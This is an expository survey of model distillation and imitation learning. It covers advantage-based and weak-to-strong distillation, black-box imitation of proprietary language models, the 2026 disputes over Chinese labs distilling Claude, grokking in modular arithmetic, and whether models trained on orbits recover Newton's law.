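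A forward-KL step would help in this example, because it moves every probability towards the teacher's in proportion to the difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that forward cross-entropy improves the student under certain local assumptions. But Sabbaghi and colleagues show that it can also fail in tasks with several steps, because the teacher may start with a method that it can finish but the student often cannot. For example, if the student succeeds 50% of the time after its own first step and 20% of the time after the teacher's, copying the teacher's first step lowers the student's success rate.

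To see how often this happens, Sabbaghi and colleagues replaced one token in each of 512 solutions from a student model with the teacher's top-ranked token, then let the student finish. Changing the token where the two models disagreed most turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues found in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that a teacher's guidance was more useful on the student's failed attempts than on its successful ones.

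Sabbaghi and colleagues' remedy, *advantage-based distillation*, weights each of the teacher's tokens by its *advantage*, the amount it changes the student's own chance of success. In the example above, the teacher's first step has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so training makes it less likely. Measuring every advantage directly would require many extra attempts, but the method can estimate the training objective from the student's ordinary attempts and their final rewards. With this method, the student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 35.0% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 32.6% for the better form of ordinary distillation and 22.3% for GRPO.

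Advantages are computed from the task's reward, so the student's target is no longer the teacher's outputs. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that a student identical to its teacher does not get worse after a small enough ideal update, and that it improves if some of its actions are better than others. They also prove that adding a reward to the distillation loss does not guarantee improvement, because the imitation term can still train the student to take steps it cannot follow up.

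### Weak teachers as a source of direction

Ordinary on-policy distillation works worst when the teacher is weaker than the student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that weaker teachers gave fast early gains that soon levelled off. Two methods from 2026 use only the change that training made in a weak model, not the model's overall level of ability.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, build an artificial teacher from three models. For each possible next token, its probability is proportional to

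base × (better weak model / worse weak model)^α

where "base" is the strong student before distillation. If the worse weak model and the base were the same model, this would be Yang and colleagues' formula with λ = α. Suppose the student is right half the time on a two-option question, and two small models are right 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 1, the artificial teacher is right about 63% of the time, although both small models are much worse than the student. What matters is that the better small model puts more weight on the right answer than the worse one does.

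In the main experiment, the student had 8 billion parameters and the weak pair was a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student, Yu and colleagues' method | 51.8 | 60.9 |

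The student outperformed the small expert in mathematics but not in programming. The expert had learned from a verifier, so some outside feedback reached the student indirectly. Another experiment removed this feedback by using two ordinary models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, which scored 14.9% and 1.7% in mathematics. The student still improved from 17.0% to 23.0%, a higher score than it could have reached by copying either model.

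*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) goes further and doesn't use the weak teacher as a target at all. The student learns from a verifier instead. At each token, the method splits the student's update into a part along the direction in which training moved the weak teacher and a perpendicular part, then enlarges only the first. For example, if the teacher's direction is the first axis and the method doubles that part, an update of (3, 4) becomes (6, 4). An update of (−3, 4) becomes (−6, 4), so the method also strengthens changes that go against the teacher when the verifier supports them. An update of zero stays zero, so the teacher can speed up learning without changing where an ideal learner would stop.

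With teachers of about 4 billion parameters and students of about 8 billion, this method reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO, then kept improving while ordinary distillation levelled off. A student that learned from four small specialists eventually outperformed all of them. The comparison with GRPO includes only the student's updates, not the reinforcement learning that each teacher needed first. The method is easiest to justify when the small models already exist, for example from an earlier generation.

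## Imitating language models through their text outputs

Most companies that sell access to a leading language model keep its weights and full output probabilities private. This rules out on-policy distillation, but a competitor or an academic can still collect the model's replies and fine-tune another model, the student, on them. This is called black-box imitation. The student's gain in ability depends on what the replies contain and what the student has already learned.

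### Early copies of ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to the original. The makers of one such model, Vicuna, put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims by fine-tuning models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations people had posted online.

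About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall, programming and school mathematics, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. More imitation data did not raise the ratings, and it lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. Starting from a larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

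The crowd workers were not experts, and Gudibande and colleagues left out programming prompts because such raters could not judge them reliably. One of their examples shows what a non-expert could miss. The question was how actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method, improves on an older one called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the student's was wrong throughout. For instance, the student's answer described standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when it uses no critic.

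### Why style is easier to copy than knowledge

Suppose a student trains on 100,000 of ChatGPT's answers. Nearly all of them are confident and well organised, so the student sees that style about 100,000 times and can use it in reply to any prompt. The year a particular bridge opened might appear only once, and learning it doesn't help with any other bridge. Style is therefore like an underlying rule, while facts have to be learned one by one. If a prompt asks for a fact the student never learned, the student can still write a confident, well-organised reply that gets the fact wrong.

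Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. Training on 100,000 answers on many subjects did not improve accuracy on Natural Questions, but training only on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions raised it sharply. So a student can gain knowledge from a teacher's text when the text covers the right subject. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to state facts the student already had in the form the benchmark requires. Tang and Yang's distilled students likewise learned a new way of combining steps far more readily than new facts.

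Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. They allowed that a far larger and more varied dataset might produce a broader copy, and 150 million tokens is small by later standards. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, came to 20 billion tokens, over 130 times as much. The 20 billion figure comes from *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 post in the newsletter Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models.

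### Training on written reasoning

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a student can train on that reasoning as well as the answer. The adder example shows why this could matter. Suppose the teacher adds ten numbers modulo 113 and gives only the final total. There are more than 10²⁰ possible lists, and the data doesn't show how a list leads to its total. If the teacher instead writes a running total after each number, every step is one of only 12,769 sums. A student that learns those sums and works through the list in order can add any ten numbers modulo 113.

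Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a leading model's answers would be very hard to train on without its reasoning. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation.

According to Lambert, reasoning text is most useful early in a student's post-training. Developers first fine-tune the model on responses to about a million prompts, which gives it the habit of reasoning. They then generate more data, discard the bad responses and run a lot of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes text from frontier models as an efficient way to get reasoning started.

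This mixture of methods makes it hard to tell how much copying contributed when a student outperforms its teacher. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which for a time (he thinks with version 3.5) was ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of this lead to distillation from Opus, helped by fast iteration and high-quality data. Careful selection of Opus's outputs may have helped too. But Sonnet also had its own pretraining, so its lead does not show that copying filtered text is enough to beat a teacher.

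Lambert reports that OpenThoughts and Olmo, two projects that publish their reasoning data, had great difficulty using the strongest available models as teachers, and that the best teacher was often a smaller, surprising model. The capacity gap is one possible reason, and experiments with agents suggest another.

### When the strongest agent was the worst teacher

A terminal agent is a language model that works on a computer by typing commands and reading the results. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared four teachers for such agents. They turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks with automatic tests, and kept 8,100 successful runs from each teacher on the same tasks. They then fine-tuned students of 8 and 32 billion parameters on each teacher's runs.

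The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate benchmark. Before fine-tuning, the students scored 2.5% and 3.4%. The training loss is for the larger student at the end of training.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average steps per run | Training loss | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 0.063 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
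| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 0.070 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 0.063 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 0.183 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Claude was the strongest of the four teachers but produced the weakest students, and the best students came from the weakest teacher. The official leaderboard gives Claude a lower score, 62.9%, but that is still the highest of the four. DeepSeek was the hardest teacher to imitate. Its loss was 0.183, so the student typically gave DeepSeek's next token a probability of about 83%, compared with about 94% for Claude's.

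Yang and colleagues interpret the high loss as a sign that DeepSeek had something to teach that the student lacked. That may be true here, but being hard to imitate does not by itself make a teacher good, since a teacher that produced random text would be even harder to imitate. The pattern also depends on a single teacher, because the other three had nearly the same loss but produced students of different quality.

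A better explanation is that DeepSeek more often checked related files and folders before acting, for example by listing a folder before creating a file there or reading a script before running it. Yang and colleagues measured the share of each teacher's actions that followed such a check. It was 13.4% for DeepSeek, 7.3% for GLM-5, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 2.5% for Claude. A strong model can often guess a file's contents correctly, but a weaker student that learns to guess instead of checking will often be wrong. This resembles the imitation gap in robot tasks, except that the teacher's extra information is in its weights rather than in its observations. Claude had also written the tasks from the Stack Overflow questions, which may partly explain its low share.

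The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing one teacher's behaviour. When Yang and colleagues told Claude to inspect the relevant files before changing anything, the share of its actions that followed a relevant inspection rose from 2.5% to 6.6%. The larger student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%, almost as high as with DeepSeek as the teacher. The instruction also raised Claude's own success rate on the training tasks from 88.7% to 95.4%.

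In another test, the researchers left DeepSeek's inspection steps in the text but stopped training the student to predict them. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Because this also removed about 40% of the steps the student learned from, they ran a fairer comparison in which every version lost the same number of training steps. The score fell to 19.7% when the lost steps were inspections of unrelated files, and to about 17% when they were inspections of files the teacher later used.

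DeepSeek's runs were longer than the others, but length does not seem to explain why it was the best teacher. On a set of hard tasks, students trained on its longest successful runs did slightly worse than those trained on its shortest, even though the longest runs contained more errors and recoveries. DeepSeek also remained the best teacher when Yang and colleagues removed every run containing an error message.

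Even DeepSeek's failed runs were useful for training a capable student. The larger student scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed runs, slightly more than after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude. The smaller student scored only 3.5% with the failed runs. Keeping only successful runs would have discarded data from which the larger student could learn how to work through tasks.

None of these students came close to matching its teacher. In the main comparison, they trained only on runs that had passed their tests, so removing the teacher's failures was not enough to match the teacher. The best student, trained on about 15,300 of DeepSeek's runs, including the failures, reached 24.3%.

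### Accusations against rival companies

Copying of this kind is routine inside companies. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Companies also learn from models they do not own. Lambert notes in a later Interconnects post, *The distillation panic*, that Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from open Chinese ones. The 2026 dispute is about companies that train on a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

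In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this in over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the laboratory sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
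| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of such laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it did not measure how much any model had gained.

In April, when the White House took up the issue in a memorandum, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made similar accusations. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and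 Grok since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and stated that it significantly shortened development and cut costs.

China's foreign ministry rejected the US claims as "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporters. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. This defends distillation in general, but the American complaint is about its use without permission.

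### How much copying contributes

Lambert has made the most detailed public case that the effect is limited. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for the training of a large model. If the exchanges of Moonshot and MiniMax ran to 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he accepts could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. (At the same length, even DeepSeek's exchanges would come to at least ten times Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset.)

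But Lambert doubts that copying is crucial, because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. In that stage, the student must produce its own attempts, which take up most of the computation and cannot be replaced with text from another model. He expects the contribution of copied text to keep shrinking as this stage grows. He thinks copying helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics.

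*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* also argues that copying is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing access would not slow it much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some labs. It expects independent labs to suffer more than those inside big technology companies, which have valuable data of their own.

The main opposing argument comes from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, which argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research itself. On this view, even a small head start could grow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to think that laboratories that keep up with less computing power may have had outside help, since they are unlikely to find new methods much faster than those with more. But they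 can also learn from published research, so a small gap between the countries does not show that Chinese developers copied outputs.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, is the most disputed case. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact as a teacher because there was too little time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, about five weeks before Moonshot's announcement. Both could be right, since a company can collect data that makes little difference to the finished model.

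The agencies list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original versions of both, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

### Can a copying company get ahead?

Some American officials who accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models also argue that distillation limits how well the resulting models can perform. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, ABC News reported. The White House memorandum made the weaker claim that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and appear comparable only on selected benchmarks.

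Gudibande and colleagues' results support the weaker claim for small students that only copied. They do not show that these companies' models could never surpass their teachers, because the companies also pretrain their own models and use reinforcement learning. Premise 4 of the ceiling argument therefore fails. The agencies also accuse most of the companies of copying several American models, and a student can beat all its teachers by learning from each one's strengths. Lambert compared the claim that Chinese models could never pass American ones to saying that Sonnet could never beat Opus.

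Some evidence suggests that Chinese models have passed an alleged teacher on particular tasks, though it doesn't show that copying caused the improvement. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so they may favor its model. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, agrees that the White House's claim used to be true but cites the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. In *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert judged that K3 had cut the overall gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

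### What usage counts leave out

The public evidence consists mostly of counts of exchanges and tokens, which measure how much text a company collected but not how much ability its model gained. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions.

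Equal amounts of text can have very different effects on a student. In the terminal experiments, 8,100 runs raised the same student to 15.5% or 20.6% depending on the teacher, and 2,500 failed runs from one teacher improved the student slightly more than 8,100 successful runs from another. Lambert notes that researchers have also seen many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse.

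The counts also combine different uses. A company might train on Claude's replies directly, have Claude clean up data it already owns, or have Claude grade a student's answers. Grading is not imitation, because the student learns from scores for its own outputs. The counts may be too low, because they include only the exchanges that the teacher's owner detected and attributed.

Even a complete record of the text a company used would not show how its model would have performed without that text. Suppose two laboratories train on the same million replies and their models both score 62% on a test. If one model would have scored 60% without the replies and the other 40%, copying raised the first score by 2 points and the second by 22. Measuring the gain would require training the same base model twice, once with the copied text and once with the best substitute the laboratory could have obtained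 legitimately, such as text from an open model.

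## What it takes to recover the rule behind the outputs

Two students can give the same answers to every training question even though one has stored the answers and the other works them out. A student can agree with a rule at three levels:

1. It gives the rule's answer on every training input.
2. It gives the rule's answer on every possible input.
3. It also computes the answer by the same procedure.

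A student that is right on every possible input has learned the underlying rule, whatever steps it takes. For example, one person might test whether a number is divisible by 3 by dividing it, and another by checking whether the sum of its digits is divisible by 3, and both will always be right. The procedure matters once the task changes. Division also works as a test for 7, but adding up the digits does not. The task also changed in the tests of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when the picture cards took new values.

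### Many rules fit the same answers

Suppose a student trains on correct answers to 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, or about 3,830 of them. There are 113^8,939 ways to fill in the other 8,939 answers, a number with more than 18,000 digits. Only one of these ways matches addition modulo 113, but all of them fit the training answers perfectly, so they all have the same training loss.

The student must therefore favour some rules over others for reasons that do not come from the data, a preference called its *inductive bias*. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) relates this bias to Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, which states roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible functions. A method that is good at finding addition must be bad at finding something else. A preference for short descriptions helps here because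 a single instruction covers all 12,769 entries in the full table: add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

### How a small network learned to add

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that small networks can memorise their training answers to modular arithmetic problems and only much later learn to answer new ones. They called this delayed improvement *grokking*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was computing. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks used in language models, on correct answers to 30% of the sums modulo 113. It soon got all the training sums right but solved new ones only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

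The network turns numbers into angles. On a clock face with 113 hours, 100 is 100/113 of a turn and 50 is 50/113. Together they make one full turn plus 37/113, so the hand stops at 37, which is the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. Full turns do not change where the hand points, so the network does not take the remainder in a separate step.

In practice, the network uses several clocks that run at different speeds. At frequency k, it turns the numbers a and b into the angles A = w_k a and B = w_k b, where w_k = 2πk/113, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine. It combines the two angles with a standard identity, and does the same for the sine:

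cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It then scores each possible answer c by adding up, over its frequencies,

cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Each of these cosines is 1 when c is right, but a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 alone gives the right answer, 37, a score of 1 and a wrong answer, 45, a score of 0.998. The network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five together give 37 a score of 5 and 45 a score of about 1.4.

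Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The network's weights and internal activity rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased. A formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer. The best evidence came from altering the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70%.

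Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues follow its development during training. The network memorised the training answers in the first 1,400 passes. It built the trigonometric method over the next 8,000, but its performance on new sums stayed poor. It then shed the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to *weight decay*, a penalty that shrinks a network's weights throughout training. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the memorised table, so the penalty favours it. Their networks did not learn the rule without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats this kind of learning as a competition between a part of the network that memorises and a more efficient part that generalises.

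### Different procedures for the same sums

Networks can agree on every modular sum and still compute it in different ways. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers have obtained qualitatively different mechanisms just by changing the training settings. Simple one-layer networks used every available frequency, which would be 56 for sums modulo 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine inputs, can solve the task without the trigonometric identities.

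Even so, the trigonometric method appears in more than one kind of model. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in image generators that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

A simple procedure can also be hard to recognise. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network performing multiplication modulo 113 turns it into addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found networks using a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. When this network was analysed in terms of exponents, only a few frequencies stood out.

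### Learning the rule from a teacher that makes mistakes

These networks all learned from correct answers. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of the 9,409 sums modulo 97, but replaced 35% of the training answers with random numbers. This left about 3,060 right answers and 1,650 wrong ones. The result depended on the strength of the weight decay.

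| Weight decay | Wrong training answers the network reproduced | New sums it got right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 5 | Some | Nearly all |
| 15 | Almost none | Nearly all |
| 20 | Almost none | Nearly all at first, then no more than by chance |

With a weight decay of 15, the network matched only about 65% of its training answers because it gave the right sum where the training answer was wrong. Premise 1 of the ceiling argument fails here, since the student does not reproduce its teacher's outputs. The network corrected the errors by learning from the right answers to other questions. This differs from taking a majority vote at low temperature, which needs several answers to the same question, because the network saw only one answer to each.

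With no weight decay, the network learned the rule and memorised the errors as well. Doshi and colleagues could tell which neurons did which by measuring how periodic their weights were. If u_k is the strength of frequency k in a neuron's weights, the measure is

Σ |u_k|⁴ / (Σ |u_k|²)²

The measure of a neuron's periodicity equals 1 when all the neuron's strength is at one frequency and 1/97 when it is spread evenly over all frequencies. Deleting the least periodic neurons removed the memorised wrong answers, and the network still solved new sums. When the most periodic neurons were deleted instead, the network kept those wrong answers but could no longer solve new sums.

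A network without weight decay could still learn the rule. This seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' result, but the two groups used different networks and losses. Doshi and colleagues mostly used squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss in imitation, their networks needed much more regularisation and corrected the wrong answers only within a narrow range of weight decay. Too few training examples or too many wrong answers also made the networks memorise everything and fail on new sums. Outside arithmetic, weight decay also helped a network correct errors when it learned handwritten digits from partly wrong labels.

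The errors in these experiments followed no pattern, so a network could reproduce them only by storing each one. Suppose the faulty adder instead gave an answer one too high whenever the first number was above 100. It would be wrong on 10.6% of questions, but a short procedure would describe all its answers. A preference for short procedures would then do little to stop the student from learning the teacher's errors.

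Researchers can also build the preference into the network's design. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts the architecture so that the network has less room to memorise, with the aim of skipping the long delay before it learns the rule.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In modular addition, a student that is right on every input has learned all there is to learn about the task. In science, a model can make excellent predictions and still miss the law behind them. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately as ellipses in the 17th century. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation, which also applies to many other problems:

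F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions extremely well, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then applied an *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a model generalises from a little data on a new task:

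1. Make 100 small datasets in which each output is a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Compare the copies' predictions on new orbits with those of an "oracle" that receives the masses, positions and velocities directly.

A model that bases its predictions on these quantities should make similar predictions for physically similar situations, whichever dataset it has just learned. The orbit model often failed to do this, and it also often gave similar predictions for very different situations.

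In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions all five times. Training the model on pairs of bodies with similar masses did not help.

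Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why good prediction may not be enough to recover the underlying rule. Networks trained on records of games almost always chose legal moves, but they tended not to distinguish between different boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Predicting a legal move does not require information about the parts of the board that don't affect which moves are legal, so training does little to make the network track them.

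In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa limits the question to whether models have made the step from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they can.

### Objections to the orbit study

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens carried no information about which bins were close together in space, so the model had to learn this during training, and it never fully did. A linear readout of position from its token representations reached an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model cannot compute the distances that Newton's law requires.

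Liu and colleagues gave their own model continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The model then predicted orbits well but still did not tend to learn Newton's law. What it learned depended on how many past positions it was given.

| Past positions visible | Readout of the force (R²) | Readout of the ellipse's shape (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
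| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough in principle because Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration from where it is. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous − GM × current × Δt² / r³

where M is the sun's mass and r is the planet's distance from it. With 100 positions, the model can instead fit an ellipse and continue it. Fitting an ellipse also gave more accurate predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise.

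These results challenge Vafa and colleagues' explanation of the failure but support their main conclusion, since the model that predicted better was the less Newtonian one. They also show how much the rule a model learns can depend on its design. Liu and colleagues knew in advance that two positions would suffice, but someone looking for an unknown law would not know this. Their task was also simpler because every simulated sun had the same mass, so the model never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

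Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that testing a model by fine-tuning it can destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal. In their version of the orbit experiment, a linear readout from the unchanged model recovered the inverse-square law in unfamiliar conditions, with a correlation above 0.90. Methods that altered the model could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Fine-tuning had made the model discard changing quantities such as speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass.

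A linear readout shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Vafa and colleagues make this point in favour of their own test, which measures what a model does when it learns something new. Both groups may be right, because the orbit model could contain information about forces and still fail to use it after fine-tuning. Adapting the model to a new physics problem by fine-tuning would be equally difficult whether or not it contains that information.

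Training on rewards does not guarantee an accurate model of the world either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. If the internal model is accurate, predicting the next internal state should give the same result as observing the real next state and encoding it:

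predicted next state(z_t, a_t) = z_(t+1)

Some agents earned high rewards although their predictions were inaccurate just a few steps ahead. Researchers removed the parts of one agent that estimated rewards and chose actions, so that it had to plan with its internal model alone. When the agent had learned from images, its score fell sharply on two of three tasks, because the removed parts had been compensating for the poor predictions.

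### Learning by asking questions

Unlike the students so far, which learned from examples chosen by someone else, a student that can choose its own questions may be able to identify a rule exactly. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gave an algorithm that does this for *finite automata*, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string at the end.

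Angluin's learner can make two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether the machine accepts a particular string. An *equivalence query* checks whether a complete automaton proposed by the learner is correct. If it is not, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a string that only one of the two machines accepts.

Suppose the target accepts strings of the letter *a* whose length is a multiple of three:

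1. The learner asks about the empty string, *a* and *aa*. The target accepts only the empty string.
2. The learner has no reason yet to treat *a* and *aa* differently, so it proposes a machine with two states that accepts only the empty string.
3. The teacher gives *aaa* as a counterexample, because the target accepts it.
4. The learner now sees that adding one letter to *aa* gives an accepted string, while adding one to *a* does not. The two strings must therefore lead to different states.
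5. It proposes a machine with three states, which is correct.

Each counterexample reveals at least one missing state, so a target with n states requires at most n − 1 counterexamples. The total number of questions grows only polynomially with n and the length of the counterexamples. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, membership queries alone cannot identify the target, because infinitely many automata-definable languages fit any finite set of answers. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that engineers have widely used the algorithm to design and check systems.

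Few teachers can answer an equivalence query. A human driver can say how they would steer in a given situation, as DAgger requires, but cannot inspect a network and find a situation where it would steer differently from them. A student can instead compare its proposed rule with the teacher's answers on random inputs, but it will probably miss rare disagreements. And if the teacher is consistently wrong, the algorithm learns the teacher's faulty rule exactly.

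Some rules have short descriptions but are out of reach for any practical student, even one that can query the teacher on any input. A *pseudorandom function* is easy to compute with a short secret key, but without the key, no efficient program can distinguish its outputs from random ones, even if the program chooses the inputs. A student could memorise the outputs it has seen but would predict new ones no better than chance. A few outputs normally contain enough information to identify a 128-bit key, but finding it could mean searching through about 2^128 possibilities.

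### Reading the rule from the teacher's weights

Someone who has the program for a pseudorandom function, including the key, can simply copy it. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, analyses more generally how much a student gains from access to the teacher's internals. In that theory, the student receives the complete teacher f along with some sample inputs, and looks for a simpler model g that rarely disagrees with it:

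error(g) = probability that g(x) ≠ f(x)

A black-box imitator has the same goal but sees only the teacher's answers to the sample inputs.

Boix-Adserà's main example is a network that has learned a *decision tree*, a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. The network does not store the tree in a readable form. Suppose, though, that for every chain of answers in the tree, some weighted sum of the network's neurons equals 1 when an input follows that chain and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can then look inside the network for signs of a particular chain instead of inferring the whole tree from the network's outputs.

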